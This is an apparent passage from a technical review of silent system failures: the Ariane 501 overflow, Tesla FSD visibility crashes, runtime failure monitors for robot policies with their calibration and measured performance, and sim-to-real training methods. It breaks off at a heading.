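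Ariane 501, the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, failed on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to a single conversion of a number. The rocket's inertial reference system, which calculates position and motion, ran software taken largely from Ariane 4. One function in this software aligned the system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This had allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown on Ariane 4, but the function served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5.

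The failure then took five steps:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4.
2. A value in the alignment function that depends on this velocity grew too large for the 16-bit integer into which the program converted it. Such an integer can hold at most 32,767.
3. The conversion had no protection against this, so the program raised an error and the unit shut down. The backup unit, with identical hardware and software, had failed in the same way 72 milliseconds earlier.
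4. The unit sent a diagnostic message, and the main computer interpreted it as flight data.
5. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that did not exist. The rocket turned sharply into the airstream and broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence.

The engineers had identified seven conversions that could overflow, but deliberately left three unprotected to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that these three values were physically limited or had a large margin, which was true for Ariane 4. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the full flight simulations used a software stand-in for the real unit. Investigators later reproduced the failure by running the actual software with the actual trajectory.

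Ariane 4's successful flights were therefore good evidence about the software only at the velocities that Ariane 4 reached. A ground test with the new trajectory would have exposed the error, even if nobody had predicted what might go wrong. Duplication helps when a component breaks at random, but the backup ran an identical program on the same input, so both failed together, much as the seven robotaxis did.

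The unit inside the rocket also detected and reported the error, but the main computer could not distinguish the report from a measurement.

### What incident reports can and cannot establish

One well-documented accident is enough to prove that a mechanism exists. It can also refute a general claim, such as the claim that a backup makes a system safe or that a car can handle all conditions. Investigators can often find out which signal stayed normal and who was relying on it. Experiments rarely show this because they seldom include a tired driver or a control room. With the original software and data, investigators may even be able to reproduce the failure, as they did for Ariane. Tesla's estimate of three crashes out of nine is about what would have happened with different software, which is harder to establish. Tesla was also judging its own product, and outsiders cannot check the result.

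Incident reports cannot show how common a mechanism is. Suppose that a detector fails N times in poor visibility, that a share c of these failures ends in a crash, and that investigators learn of a share r of those crashes and connect them with the system. The number of known crashes is then, on average,

known crashes = N · c · r

Very different values of N fit the same nine crashes. The shares below are invented for illustration.

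| Failures that end in a crash (c) | Crashes that investigators identify (r) | Failures behind nine known crashes (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 18,000 |

The share c is probably small, because most drivers can see fog and many will brake in time. Their attention hides the detector's failure from the crash statistics, just as feedback hides a weakening actuator. As drivers trust the system more and pay less attention, crashes can become more frequent even if the detector gets no worse.

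The share r depends on incomplete records. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. The nine crashes are therefore more likely to be an undercount than a full list, and a change in their number over time could reflect better labelling rather than a change in how often such crashes happen.

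Missing records are a bigger problem when the faulty part also determines what gets recorded. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes in fog and the detector detects the fog in 80 of them. An engineer who searches the logs for the detector's flag will find only the 80 crashes in which it worked, so the sample will omit all 20 failures. NHTSA's definition of a relevant crash partly avoids this problem because it includes crashes where the car detected poor visibility, somebody identified it afterwards, or a customer alleged it.

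Complaints have a similar bias. NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD, and Electrek (2026) reports that 62 of the 80 documented violations came from drivers, 14 from Tesla and 4 from the media. A driver notices when the car runs a red light and may complain, but hardly anyone complains that an alert failed to appear in haze if nothing happened. In January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand for the same investigation, at about 300 a day, so even records that exist may take weeks to count.

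Crashes can also be wrongly blamed on the software. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed this independently and that the car's logs could settle it. A driver in that position has an obvious reason to blame the software. NHTSA also counts a crash as relevant if FSD was on at any moment from 15 seconds before it. This includes cases where the system handed over at the last moment, but also some where the driver had been steering for some time. Redaction makes it harder for outsiders to tell these cases apart. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises this problem about federal records of three further deaths, in crashes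 where FSD or Tesla's simpler Autopilot was reportedly engaged.

Waymo can count such events more easily because it owns every car and knows which software each one runs. But its figures of six and seven construction-zone entries are not totals. The company writes that it restricted freeway driving in May after considering "these and other events".

The number of vehicles in an investigation does not measure how often a problem occurs. The number of Teslas under investigation rose from 2.4 to 3.2 million when NHTSA included newer model years, which does not mean that the problem spread to 800,000 more cars. Not all of the 3.2 million use FSD, so NHTSA asked for the number of active subscriptions. Completion figures for software recalls count the cars that received an update, whether or not it worked. Tesla updated about two million cars in a December 2023 recall meant to prevent misuse of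 Autopilot. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy, citing crashes of cars that already had it.

To calculate a crash rate, NHTSA needs to know how far the cars drove. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but only from July 2024, more than seven months after the fatal crash. The request does not separate miles driven in clear weather from those driven in fog, glare or dust. Calculating a crash rate for poor visibility requires that breakdown, and the cars' own detector cannot be relied on to provide it.

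## Trials of failure detectors

Tesla's visibility detector is a runtime monitor. Researchers can test such monitors far more thoroughly on robot arms than on cars, because an arm can fail hundreds of times without hurting anybody, and a person or a simulator can check every run afterwards.

A monitor computes a score s at each step t and compares it with a threshold η:

raise an alarm at step t if sₜ > ηₜ

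The alarm can stop the machine, call a person or hand over to a fallback controller. A lower threshold produces more alarms, both true and false. But changing the threshold can't fix a poor score. If successful runs tend to score higher than failed ones, most thresholds flag a larger share of successes than failures.

### What the score measures

Many scores measure how unfamiliar the controller's input is. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained a network f to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a known distribution. For a new observation o, their monitor computes

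z = o + f(o), score = ‖z‖²

A large score means that z would be unlikely as noise of this kind, which suggests that the observation is unfamiliar. Another tested method uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on data from successful runs. The second network isn't trained to match those outputs on other data, so a large mismatch also indicates unfamiliar data.

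A second family of scores compares the controller's plans with one another. Many controllers plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes a score called STAC that measures how much the plans change where they overlap. A controller that knows two good routes around an obstacle may pick the left one in one plan and the right one in the next purely by chance, so comparing single plans would be misleading. STAC instead draws a large batch of plans at each planning step and compares the two batches:

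sₜ = Σ D(plans made at step i, plans made at step i+1)

D is a statistical distance over the overlapping movements. The sum covers the run so far, so small but persistent inconsistencies add up.

Other monitors check whether the robot is making progress on its task. The same work gives a general-purpose vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing. This requires no training on the robot's own data, but GPT-4o, the model used in most of the tests, took 14 seconds on average to answer, so the check is suited only to failures that develop slowly. The complete system, Sentinel, runs this check alongside STAC and raises an alarm if either detects a failure.

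The fourth family uses the controller's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes between input and output. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method called SAFE, which trains a small second network to predict from these activations whether the run will fail. SAFE needs recorded failures for training, which the monitors described above can do without. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) classifies *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) as needing no failure data.

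### Conformal calibration

Most of these monitors set their threshold by conformal calibration. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Record n successful runs that played no part in training the score.
2. Note the highest score that each run reached.
3. Sort these n peaks from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α and take the peak in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.

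With 19 runs and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest peak. If the robot completes another successful run under the same conditions, that run's peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10 percent.

Engineers need at least nine calibration runs for α = 0.1 and at least 19 for α = 0.05, because with fewer the threshold would have to be a peak beyond the end of the list. The 10 percent figure is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have recorded. A single set may happen to contain mostly low peaks, which makes the threshold too low. With 19 runs and α = 0.1, there is about an 8 percent chance that the threshold gives false alarms in more than 20 percent of successful runs.

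Scores usually rise and fall during a normal run, for instance when the gripper closes. Xu and colleagues therefore use a threshold that changes over time:

ηₜ = μₜ + h·wₜ

Here μₜ is the average score at step t over one part of the successful runs, and wₜ can be larger at steps where normal runs differ more. The value of h is chosen from the remaining runs, using the largest amount by which each one exceeds the average. The limit on false alarms then applies to the whole run, not just to a single step.

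The guarantee holds only while successful runs resemble the calibration runs. If somebody moves the camera, every successful run may score above the threshold. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures. If the score were just a random number, calibration would still limit false alarms to 10 percent, but the monitor would flag only 10 percent of the failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* acknowledges that guaranteeing detection would also require failed runs for calibration. Even then, the guarantee would cover only failures similar to the recorded ones.

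### Measuring detection and warning time

The detection rate is the share of failed runs in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it does. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so a monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 50 percent.

Unlike these measures, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but the engineers may not have found it.

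Elapsed time can make a monitor look better than it is. In many simulated tests, a successful run ends as soon as the task is complete, while a failed run continues to the time limit. Jadhav and colleagues found that on one group of tasks from the Libero benchmark, a detector using only elapsed time flagged every failure, with false alarms in only 10.1 percent of successes. When they compared scores only up to the length of the shortest successful run, this detector's AUROC fell to 0.5, equivalent to chance.

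The warning time that matters to an operator is the time between the alarm and the damage. The trials mostly report other times, such as how long after the start of the run or the start of the failure the alarm came.

### Detectors trained only on successful runs

Xu and colleagues tested their scores on four simulated tasks: putting a square nut on a peg, passing a hammer between two arms, placing a can in a bin and assembling a small frame. To change the conditions, they raised the camera by 10 cm midway through a run. They also had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and clean up a spill. Most simulated settings had 1,000 or 2,000 test runs with the main type of controller, but the real-robot settings had only 20 to 50.

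Balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the robot. Both figures use whichever score did best in each setting, so an engineer choosing one beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The noise-based score was the most consistent, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons. It usually raised the alarm well before a normal run would have ended. In the examples shown, the alarm coincided with a visible event, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper. An alarm at that point is early enough to stop the robot from continuing with an empty gripper, but too late to save a fragile object.

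In this trial STAC usually raised its alarms only after a successful run would have finished. It also took 1.45 seconds per step to compute with 256 sampled plans, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the noise-based score.

Raising the camera caused little trouble for thresholds set under the original conditions. But on the real robot, most methods did worse when the towel started out crumpled or had a new colour. Some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. That may be reasonable for quality control, but the false alarm rate still exceeded the 5 percent limit the researchers had set. New thresholds based on successful runs under the changed conditions worked better, but engineers can collect those runs only if they know something has changed.

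The small number of robot runs limits the conclusions these results support. In one test with the towel under normal conditions, only two of the 20 runs failed, so the detection rate could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

### Erratic robots and robots that make no progress

Sentinel divides failures into two groups. In erratic failures, the controller's plans keep changing and the robot may hit something, so the alarm has to come quickly. In the others, the plans are consistent but the robot stalls, drifts away or does the wrong thing.

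In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box. The experimenters calibrated every monitor on 50 successful runs with normal boxes, then tested the monitors on both normal boxes and boxes of unusual sizes. The controller succeeded in 91 percent of runs with normal boxes and 41 percent with unusual ones.

| Monitor | Failures detected, unusual boxes | False alarms, normal boxes | False alarms, unusual boxes |
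|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to familiar observations | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Spread of the planned movements | 28% | 6% | 0% |
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-4o with video | 69% | 11% | 5% |
| Sentinel (STAC and GPT-4o) | 100% | 14% | 10% |

The similarity monitor had the fewest false alarms with normal boxes, but it flagged every successful run with unusual boxes. This is because it detects novelty rather than failure. STAC's false alarms barely changed, because a controller that can handle a new box still plans consistently. This was an advantage in this task, but conformal calibration did not guarantee it.

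These failures were mainly erratic. When the experimenters produced failures that were mostly a lack of progress, STAC detected only 44 percent of them. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93 percent, with 7 percent more false alarms. The model needed video. In the box task, it classified every run as a failure when given only a single image.

In the one test on a real robot, Sentinel monitored a mobile robot pushing a chair under a table. It detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. On their own, STAC detected eight of the failures and GPT-4o detected nine. With so few runs, Sentinel's true detection rate could be as low as 69 percent and its true false-alarm rate as high as 45 percent. The STAC threshold was the 95th percentile of ten successful runs, which are too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

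Half of these test runs were failures, which would be unusual for a robot in service. If the robot failed in 2 percent of 1,000 runs, and Sentinel again detected every failure and raised false alarms in 10 percent of successes, the operator would get 20 true alarms and 98 false ones. About five of every six alarms would be false, and people may well begin to ignore them.

### Preparing a monitor for expected changes

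Rajaprakash and colleagues tried to make the SAFE method more robust by changing its data. They reran the controllers with extra objects in the scene or a reworded instruction, and used these runs to train the monitor and set its threshold. They tested the resulting method, SAFECAST, in simulation and on a real arm with two VLAs, π0 and π0-FAST.

Their main measure is F1, which ignores successful runs that correctly triggered no alarm:

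F1 = 2 × detected failures / (2 × detected failures + false alarms + missed failures)

The table gives F1 for the real arm, averaged over nine thresholds from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9.

| Monitor | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE with both VLAs. But with π0, both scored lower than a rule that always predicts failure, although such a rule is useless in practice. The rule's F1 of 0.73 implies that about 58 percent of the π0 runs failed, and when failures are this common, always predicting failure gives a high F1. The average F1 also includes thresholds that allow false alarms in up to 90 percent of successful runs, which no operator would choose, so it does not show how many failures SAFECAST detects at a usable setting.

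The study also reports an area under the curve, which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. These values are not comparable with the AUROC values in other trials, because Rajaprakash and colleagues computed the curve from the thresholds they tested. On their scale, a detector that always predicts failure scores 0, whereas its ordinary AUROC would be 0.5.

The approach depends on engineers anticipating the changes. Clutter and unfamiliar objects appeared in both the added runs and the test runs, so part of the improvement may come from this overlap. The test runs also included altered lighting and new tasks, but the combined scores do not show how much the monitor improved on those.

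### Internal features in simulation and on a real robot

Activations are hard to interpret because each number mixes many quantities. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept features that were active almost only under a known condition, such as when the gripper was about to close. Their monitor tracks how long each feature stays active and how often it switches on and off. They trained it on successful and failed runs to recognize patterns that precede or accompany failure.

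Such a monitor can reveal an error that is not visible in the movement. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, the controller has selected the closing action too early. But explanations based on these features are still unreliable. A language model that used the features to describe failures of the VLA OpenVLA named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

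For the simulated test with the VLA π0.5, the researchers moved and rotated the objects until about 30 percent of attempts failed. On the real robot, one task was to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The other was to stack two cups inside a third.

| Test | AUROC (95% interval) | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, four tasks | 0.991 (0.980 to 1.000) | 99% of 77 | 3% of 88 successes |
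| Real robot, pot and lid | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.00) | 8 of 11 | 1 in 8 successes |
| Real robot, cups | 0.70 (0.49 to 0.90) | 8 of 14 | 1 in 8 successes |

The robot results are probably optimistic because they come from two different versions of the monitor, each the best of several on its task. The main version reached only 0.70 on the pot task and 0.60 on the cups, and both intervals include chance. The observed detection rate of eight out of 14 is also compatible with a true rate of about 29 to 82 percent.

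Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to the short recordings. On the robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14 percent of the recorded images showed the failure. In their simulations with OpenVLA, failed runs continued to the time limit, and about 65 percent of the images came after the failure had begun. To test whether the number of runs mattered, they trained monitors on equally small samples of the OpenVLA runs. These monitors still reached a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00, so the small number of robot runs cannot fully explain the drop. But the robot and simulation runs also differed in controller, task and surroundings, any of which could have contributed.

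If the researchers' explanation is right, the simulated result is weak evidence of early warning, because a robot that has dropped a bowl and keeps moving its empty gripper for another minute gives a monitor plenty of evidence. The median alarm in the simulated π0.5 test came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 158 for a rule that flags unusually long runs. On the pot task, the median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, which was about when the attempt went wrong. On the cup task, the monitor detected all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because the first-cup attempts ended before the arm reached any state that the monitor had learned from.

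Another test, with the VLA LingBot, used only the opening images of each run. AUROC was 0.72 for pressing a bell, where a failing arm stopped short from the start. It was 0.58 for lifting a pot, where most failures happened after both arms had grasped it, so the opening images may have contained little sign of failure.

### Monitors that keep learning

A monitor can become outdated when the lighting changes or engineers update the controller. Jadhav and colleagues tested one that learns from the outcome of every run. It keeps most of its network fixed and recalculates only the last layer, whose weights θ combine the network's features z into a score. After each run it chooses the θ that minimizes, in simplified form,

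Σ (y − θ·z)² + a‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here y is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and θ₀ denotes the original weights. The second term keeps the weights close to θ₀ until there are enough new outcomes.

The threshold changes only after successful runs. With a target of 10 percent false alarms, each false alarm raises it by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so it stays level on average when one successful run in ten triggers an alarm. When the threshold was also updated after failed runs in one set of simulated tasks, correct alarms kept raising it, which cut the detection rate from 94 to 29 percent.

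This rule guarantees, even under changing conditions, that the overall false-alarm rate after N successful runs is within 21/N of the target. That margin is 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes, but 21 points after 100, which is too loose to be useful. The rule also allows many false alarms under one set of conditions if there are few under another. In simulation, the overall rate stayed near the target, but the rate rose to between 19 and 37 percent when the lighting and the objects' colours changed together.

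Jadhav and colleagues compared the learning monitor with the same monitor left unchanged. The figures are AUROC values for runs after a change in conditions.

| Test | Unchanged monitor | Learning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Libero, ten long tasks | 0.707 | 0.736 |
| Libero, ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.748 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 |
| Libero, spatial tasks | 0.719 | 0.752 |
| Libero, spatial tasks with another controller | 0.663 | 0.656 |
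| Recorded robot runs, four VLAs | 0.536 | 0.656 |

In the four simulated tests where learning helped, it raised the score by 0.02 to 0.05, which means it would correctly order two to five more of every 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run. A simple unfamiliarity score did better than both monitors on the ten kitchen goals (0.805) but worse than both on the ten long tasks (0.663), so no family of scores was best on every test.

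The gain on robot data was larger, between 0.064 and 0.163 for each VLA, after a switch to a different task or a new version of the controller. But the unchanged monitor was a weak comparison, because it had learned from only ten runs of the old task. A monitor that started again with data from the new task already reached 0.613 without any lasting memory of the old one. Before the switch, when nothing had changed, the learning monitor did somewhat worse than the unchanged one, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.62.

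These results all come from recordings, including 434 runs on real robots, and the learning monitor has not yet been tested on a live robot. In live use, stopping a robot after an alarm would leave it unknown whether the run would have failed, which is the outcome the monitor learns from. Five calibration runs were too few to set a 10 percent threshold, so there is no false-alarm rate for the real robots. Early detection remained modest in simulation as well. On the ten long tasks, the learning monitor flagged 48 percent of failures before the time at which the shortest successful run finished, up from 39 percent without learning.

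### Smooth movement towards the wrong result

A monitor can detect a silent failure only if its score changes when the failure occurs. The table applies this to several failures, most of them from earlier experiments and examples. The entries are expectations based on how the scores work, since nobody has tested these monitors on these exact cases.

| Failure | Most promising score | Main weakness |
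|---|---|---|
| An arm wavers between two ways of grasping | Consistency of plans | The object may fall before enough inconsistency has built up |
| An arm stalls in front of a bin | Progress in the video | The answer can take many seconds |
| A heavy box slips out of the gripper | Unfamiliar input | The box looks normal until it slips |
| An arm fetches soup instead of salad dressing | Progress in the video | The model has to recognize the object and compare it with the instruction |
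| A software agent refunds 40 cents instead of 40 euros | None of the four | The agent's inputs and outputs look the same as in a correct run |

The soup failure is typical of those that are hardest to detect. The arm moves as it did in successful runs, so its plans are probably consistent. An unfamiliarity score might respond to the tin, but it might respond just as strongly to a tin standing harmlessly beside the bottle. The similarity monitor responded to the unusual boxes in the same way. The controller's internal activations might reveal the problem if they encode that the object is wrong. But if the controller has learned to repeat a movement regardless of the object, its activations may closely resemble those from a successful run.

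Goal misgeneralization is hard to detect for the same reason, since the coin-collecting program behaved just as it had in training. A monitor trained on examples of missed coins could perhaps learn to recognize them, but engineers who had such examples would already know about the problem. The scores based on unfamiliarity and consistent plans don't use the intended goal. Only a check that compares the result with the instruction addresses goal misgeneralization directly. The vision-language model in Sentinel does this, but it missed 31 percent of the failures with unusual boxes, and camera images can mislead it, as they misled the people who judged the hovering robot hand.

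Silent failures can also spoil the calibration, because every method here relies on knowing which runs succeeded. In Bedi's handover task, nearly half of the attempts that passed the robot's own check had failed. Suppose that engineers calibrate on 19 such attempts, nine of which are undetected failures, and that their score perfectly ranks every failure above every success. The alarm threshold, which is the 18th smallest peak, then comes from the second-highest of the nine failures. A new failure has only a 2 in 10 chance of exceeding it, so the monitor would miss 80 percent of failures despite the perfect score. A monitor that keeps learning from the same check would learn to treat these failures as successes. Before calibrating, engineers therefore need a separate record of each attempt's result, such as where the cube ended up.

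## Trials of training and operating methods that prevent failure

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it, so engineers also try to prevent failures. They can train a controller for a range of conditions, let it adapt while in use, or limit which of its commands reach the machine.

### The price of covering a range

Preparing a controller for change can require a higher gain, as the unstable machine from the stability example, dx/dt = x + bu, shows. Under the rule u = −kx, a deviation dies out if kb is greater than 1. At the nominal actuator strength, b = 1, any gain k above 1 is enough. A controller that must also work at b = 0.6 needs a gain above 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

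The disadvantages of the higher gain come mostly from effects this equation leaves out, such as sensor noise and delay. A sensor error of 0.1 changes the command by 0.1k. If commands take effect after a delay, the loop at b = 1 is stable for delays shorter than arccos(1/k) / √(k² − 1) seconds.

| Gain k | Weakest actuator it can handle | Change in command for a sensor error of 0.1 | Longest tolerable delay at b = 1 |
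|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.88 s |
| 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.69 s |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.51 s |

Preparing the controller for a weak actuator has made it more sensitive to a slow network.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization applies the same idea to learned controllers. Before each simulated run, the training program draws new settings ξ, such as friction and mass, from a range p(ξ). It then looks for the controller with the best average return:

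maximize over π: E[ J_ξ(π) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) gives typical ranges for simulating a four-legged robot. Foot friction varied from 0.4 to 1.1, and the mass of each body part varied from 80 to 130 percent of its nominal value. The program also applied random pushes to the body and simulated 4,096 robots at once.

Because the objective is an average, a controller can score well and still fail in part of the range of settings. If it fails completely in 2 percent of them, the average drops by only about 2 percent, but the real machine may have one of those settings. Existing theory offers little help with this problem. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known limits on the performance gap under domain randomization all assume a finite set of commands, whereas most robots'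 commands vary continuously.

A controller trained with too little randomization may still score well in simulation. As and colleagues trained controllers for a four-legged robot with either 128 or 8,192 randomized simulations running in parallel. Both versions did about equally well in simulation, but on the real robot the one trained with 128 was less stable and earned much less reward. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that a controller trained without any randomization survived 95 percent of its simulated runs at one level of difficulty, compared with 91 and 94 percent for two controllers trained with it. On the real bicycle, the first controller caused strong vibrations, and the bicycle fell over at once. The controller's simulated test had also left out randomization, so it could not have exposed the weakness.

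Too much variation also does harm. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges of variation for a humanoid robot. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the medium one and 0.27 with the wide one. The width of the range made little difference to sideways movement and turning.

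The training score is a poor guide to how much conditions should vary during training, because more variation makes training harder. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balanced a pendulum. Varying masses, inertias and motor response times by up to 10 percent lowered the average reward in training from 428 to 398. But on 1,000 test runs with varied settings, the controller trained with variation earned 643, while the one trained without it earned 440.

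Da and colleagues warn that very heavy randomization can make training unstable. A common remedy is to start with a narrow range and widen it as the controller improves.

### Measuring the machine first

Engineers can find out where in a wide range the machine lies instead of covering the whole range. In system identification, they record commands and the resulting movement, replay the commands in the simulator and adjust its settings until the two movements match. This does not always require special sensors. *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025) describes a robot that walked in reality while its simulated copy slowly fell over. After the researchers fitted the motor settings, the copy walked too.

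*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared measurement with randomization on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with hidden settings stood in for the real machine. Its pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the designer assumed 1.0 for both. Each measuring run applied random torques. The score is a negative cost, so values closer to zero are better.

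| Preparation | Average score on the hidden machine |
|---|---|
| Assumed values, no measurement | −771 |
| No measurement, training on all values from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 measuring runs | about −420 |
| 10 measuring runs | −344 |
| 50 measuring runs | −337 |

Training across the wide range helped very little, even though the range included the true values. Once any measurements were available, training at the estimated values alone worked best, and training across the widest band around them lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. After 50 runs, the estimates were still more than half as far from the true values as the designer's original guess, so the controller evidently did not need exact values.

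Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that their setting favours measurement. Only the mass and length were unknown, and with the right values the training simulator would have matched the hidden machine exactly. A real robot also has effects such as gear play and delay, which no choice of mass and length can reproduce. The controllers trained on wide ranges may also have needed longer training.

### A biped with a heavy load and an oily floor

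Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, tested a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg. They loaded it with 15 kg in one test and had it walk on an oiled plastic sheet in another. Both conditions were outside the original controller's training range, which covered loads of up to 3 kg and friction of at least 0.4.

They first compared five methods in simulation, using a second simulator in place of the real robot. The table shows how many of 100 ten-second stretches the robot completed without failure, averaged over three training runs.

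| Method | 15 kg load | Friction 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization (loads up to 20 kg, friction from 0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomization, with conditions estimated from recent movement | 70% | 95% |
| Measured load and friction | 96% | 0% |
| Learned simulator adapted to the robot | 97% | 99% |

With wide randomization alone, the robot stayed stable under the load but walked on its knees. Dai and colleagues counted this as a failure because the task was to walk upright, but a tester who counted only falls would have missed it.

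Measurement scored zero because it estimated the friction as 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. Dai and colleagues do not trace the cause of this error. Narrow randomization without measurement did better, succeeding about half the time. Measurement can also fail unnoticed, because the fitting program always returns a number and training in the wrongly adjusted simulator can look normal.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a check called offline replay error. Engineers replay a real run's commands in the simulator and average the squared difference between the real and simulated states. They should choose a run that was not used in the fitting. A small error does not prove that the fitted settings are correct, since several combinations of settings may reproduce the same recording.

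*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring first, then randomizing around whatever remains uncertain. The pendulum and biped trials support this order, but they also show that it is hard to judge how uncertain an estimate is. On the pendulum, extra variation only did harm. On the slippery floor, a range of friction values around 0.89 would have had to extend down to 0.25 to include the true value.

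The last method in the table replaces the fitted numbers with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. For the real-robot trials, the team recorded about 30 minutes of movement per task with 20 different controllers, adapted the network to these recordings, and trained the original controller further using the network as a simulator. The adapted controller succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oil. The original controller, which was unprepared for these conditions, failed every trial. With so few trials, the adapted controller's true success rates could be as low as 28 percent with the load and 48 percent on oil. The team reports no real-robot trials of the other three methods, so the results don't show whether adaptation works better than wide randomization or measurement.

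The recordings needed variety because a learned simulator can overestimate how well a controller works, as in the experiments with the trotting robot. A network trained on one controller's data predicted steady walking for another controller that actually collapsed immediately. In a simulated test with a fixed amount of data, walking scores were 0.15, 0.42 and 0.90 when the data came from 1, 50 and 320 controllers respectively. On the slippery floor, controllers trained on imagined runs of two seconds succeeded in 94 percent of simulated tests, but those trained on runs of 20 seconds succeeded in only 13 percent, probably because the network's errors had accumulated. A drawback of collecting the data is that somebody has to run imperfect controllers on a real robot under the conditions in which it tends to fail.

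### When realism hinders training

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, based on their work on the Apollo humanoid, that a more accurate simulator can hinder training. All of the above assumes that a more accurate simulator is better.

They argue in part that reinforcement learning is harder for larger robots. It starts with random movements, which in a light robot quickly turn into small steps, from which the robot learns to stand and walk. A heavy robot needs stiffer position control to hold its joints against gravity. If every dimension grows by a factor c, mass grows with c³ and the required stiffness with mass times length, or c⁴, but the available motor torque grows only with c³. A robot twice as large in every dimension therefore needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque, so random movements drive its motors to their limits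 sooner. Training is slow with realistic stiffness. It goes well with lower stiffness, but the learned controller then transfers poorly.

The other part is engineering effort. A team that has painstakingly matched one simulator to its robot can hardly spare the effort to switch to another, even one that is better for training.

One method uses two simulators, one simplified and one accurate. The simplified one has low stiffness and no joint friction, delay or torque limits. A first controller learns to walk in it, while a separate network learns to predict the robot's next pose. A second controller then trains in the accurate simulator, with a reward for following the predicted poses, and runs on the real robot without further training.

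Realism still matters in this scheme because the final controller trains in a simulator that the team has checked extensively against the hardware. The claim is only that the robot need not discover how to walk in that simulator. The scaling argument is plausible, but the position paper does not establish how much the indirect approach helps. It reports no success rates on the robot and no comparison with training directly in the accurate simulator.

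### Learning on the robot

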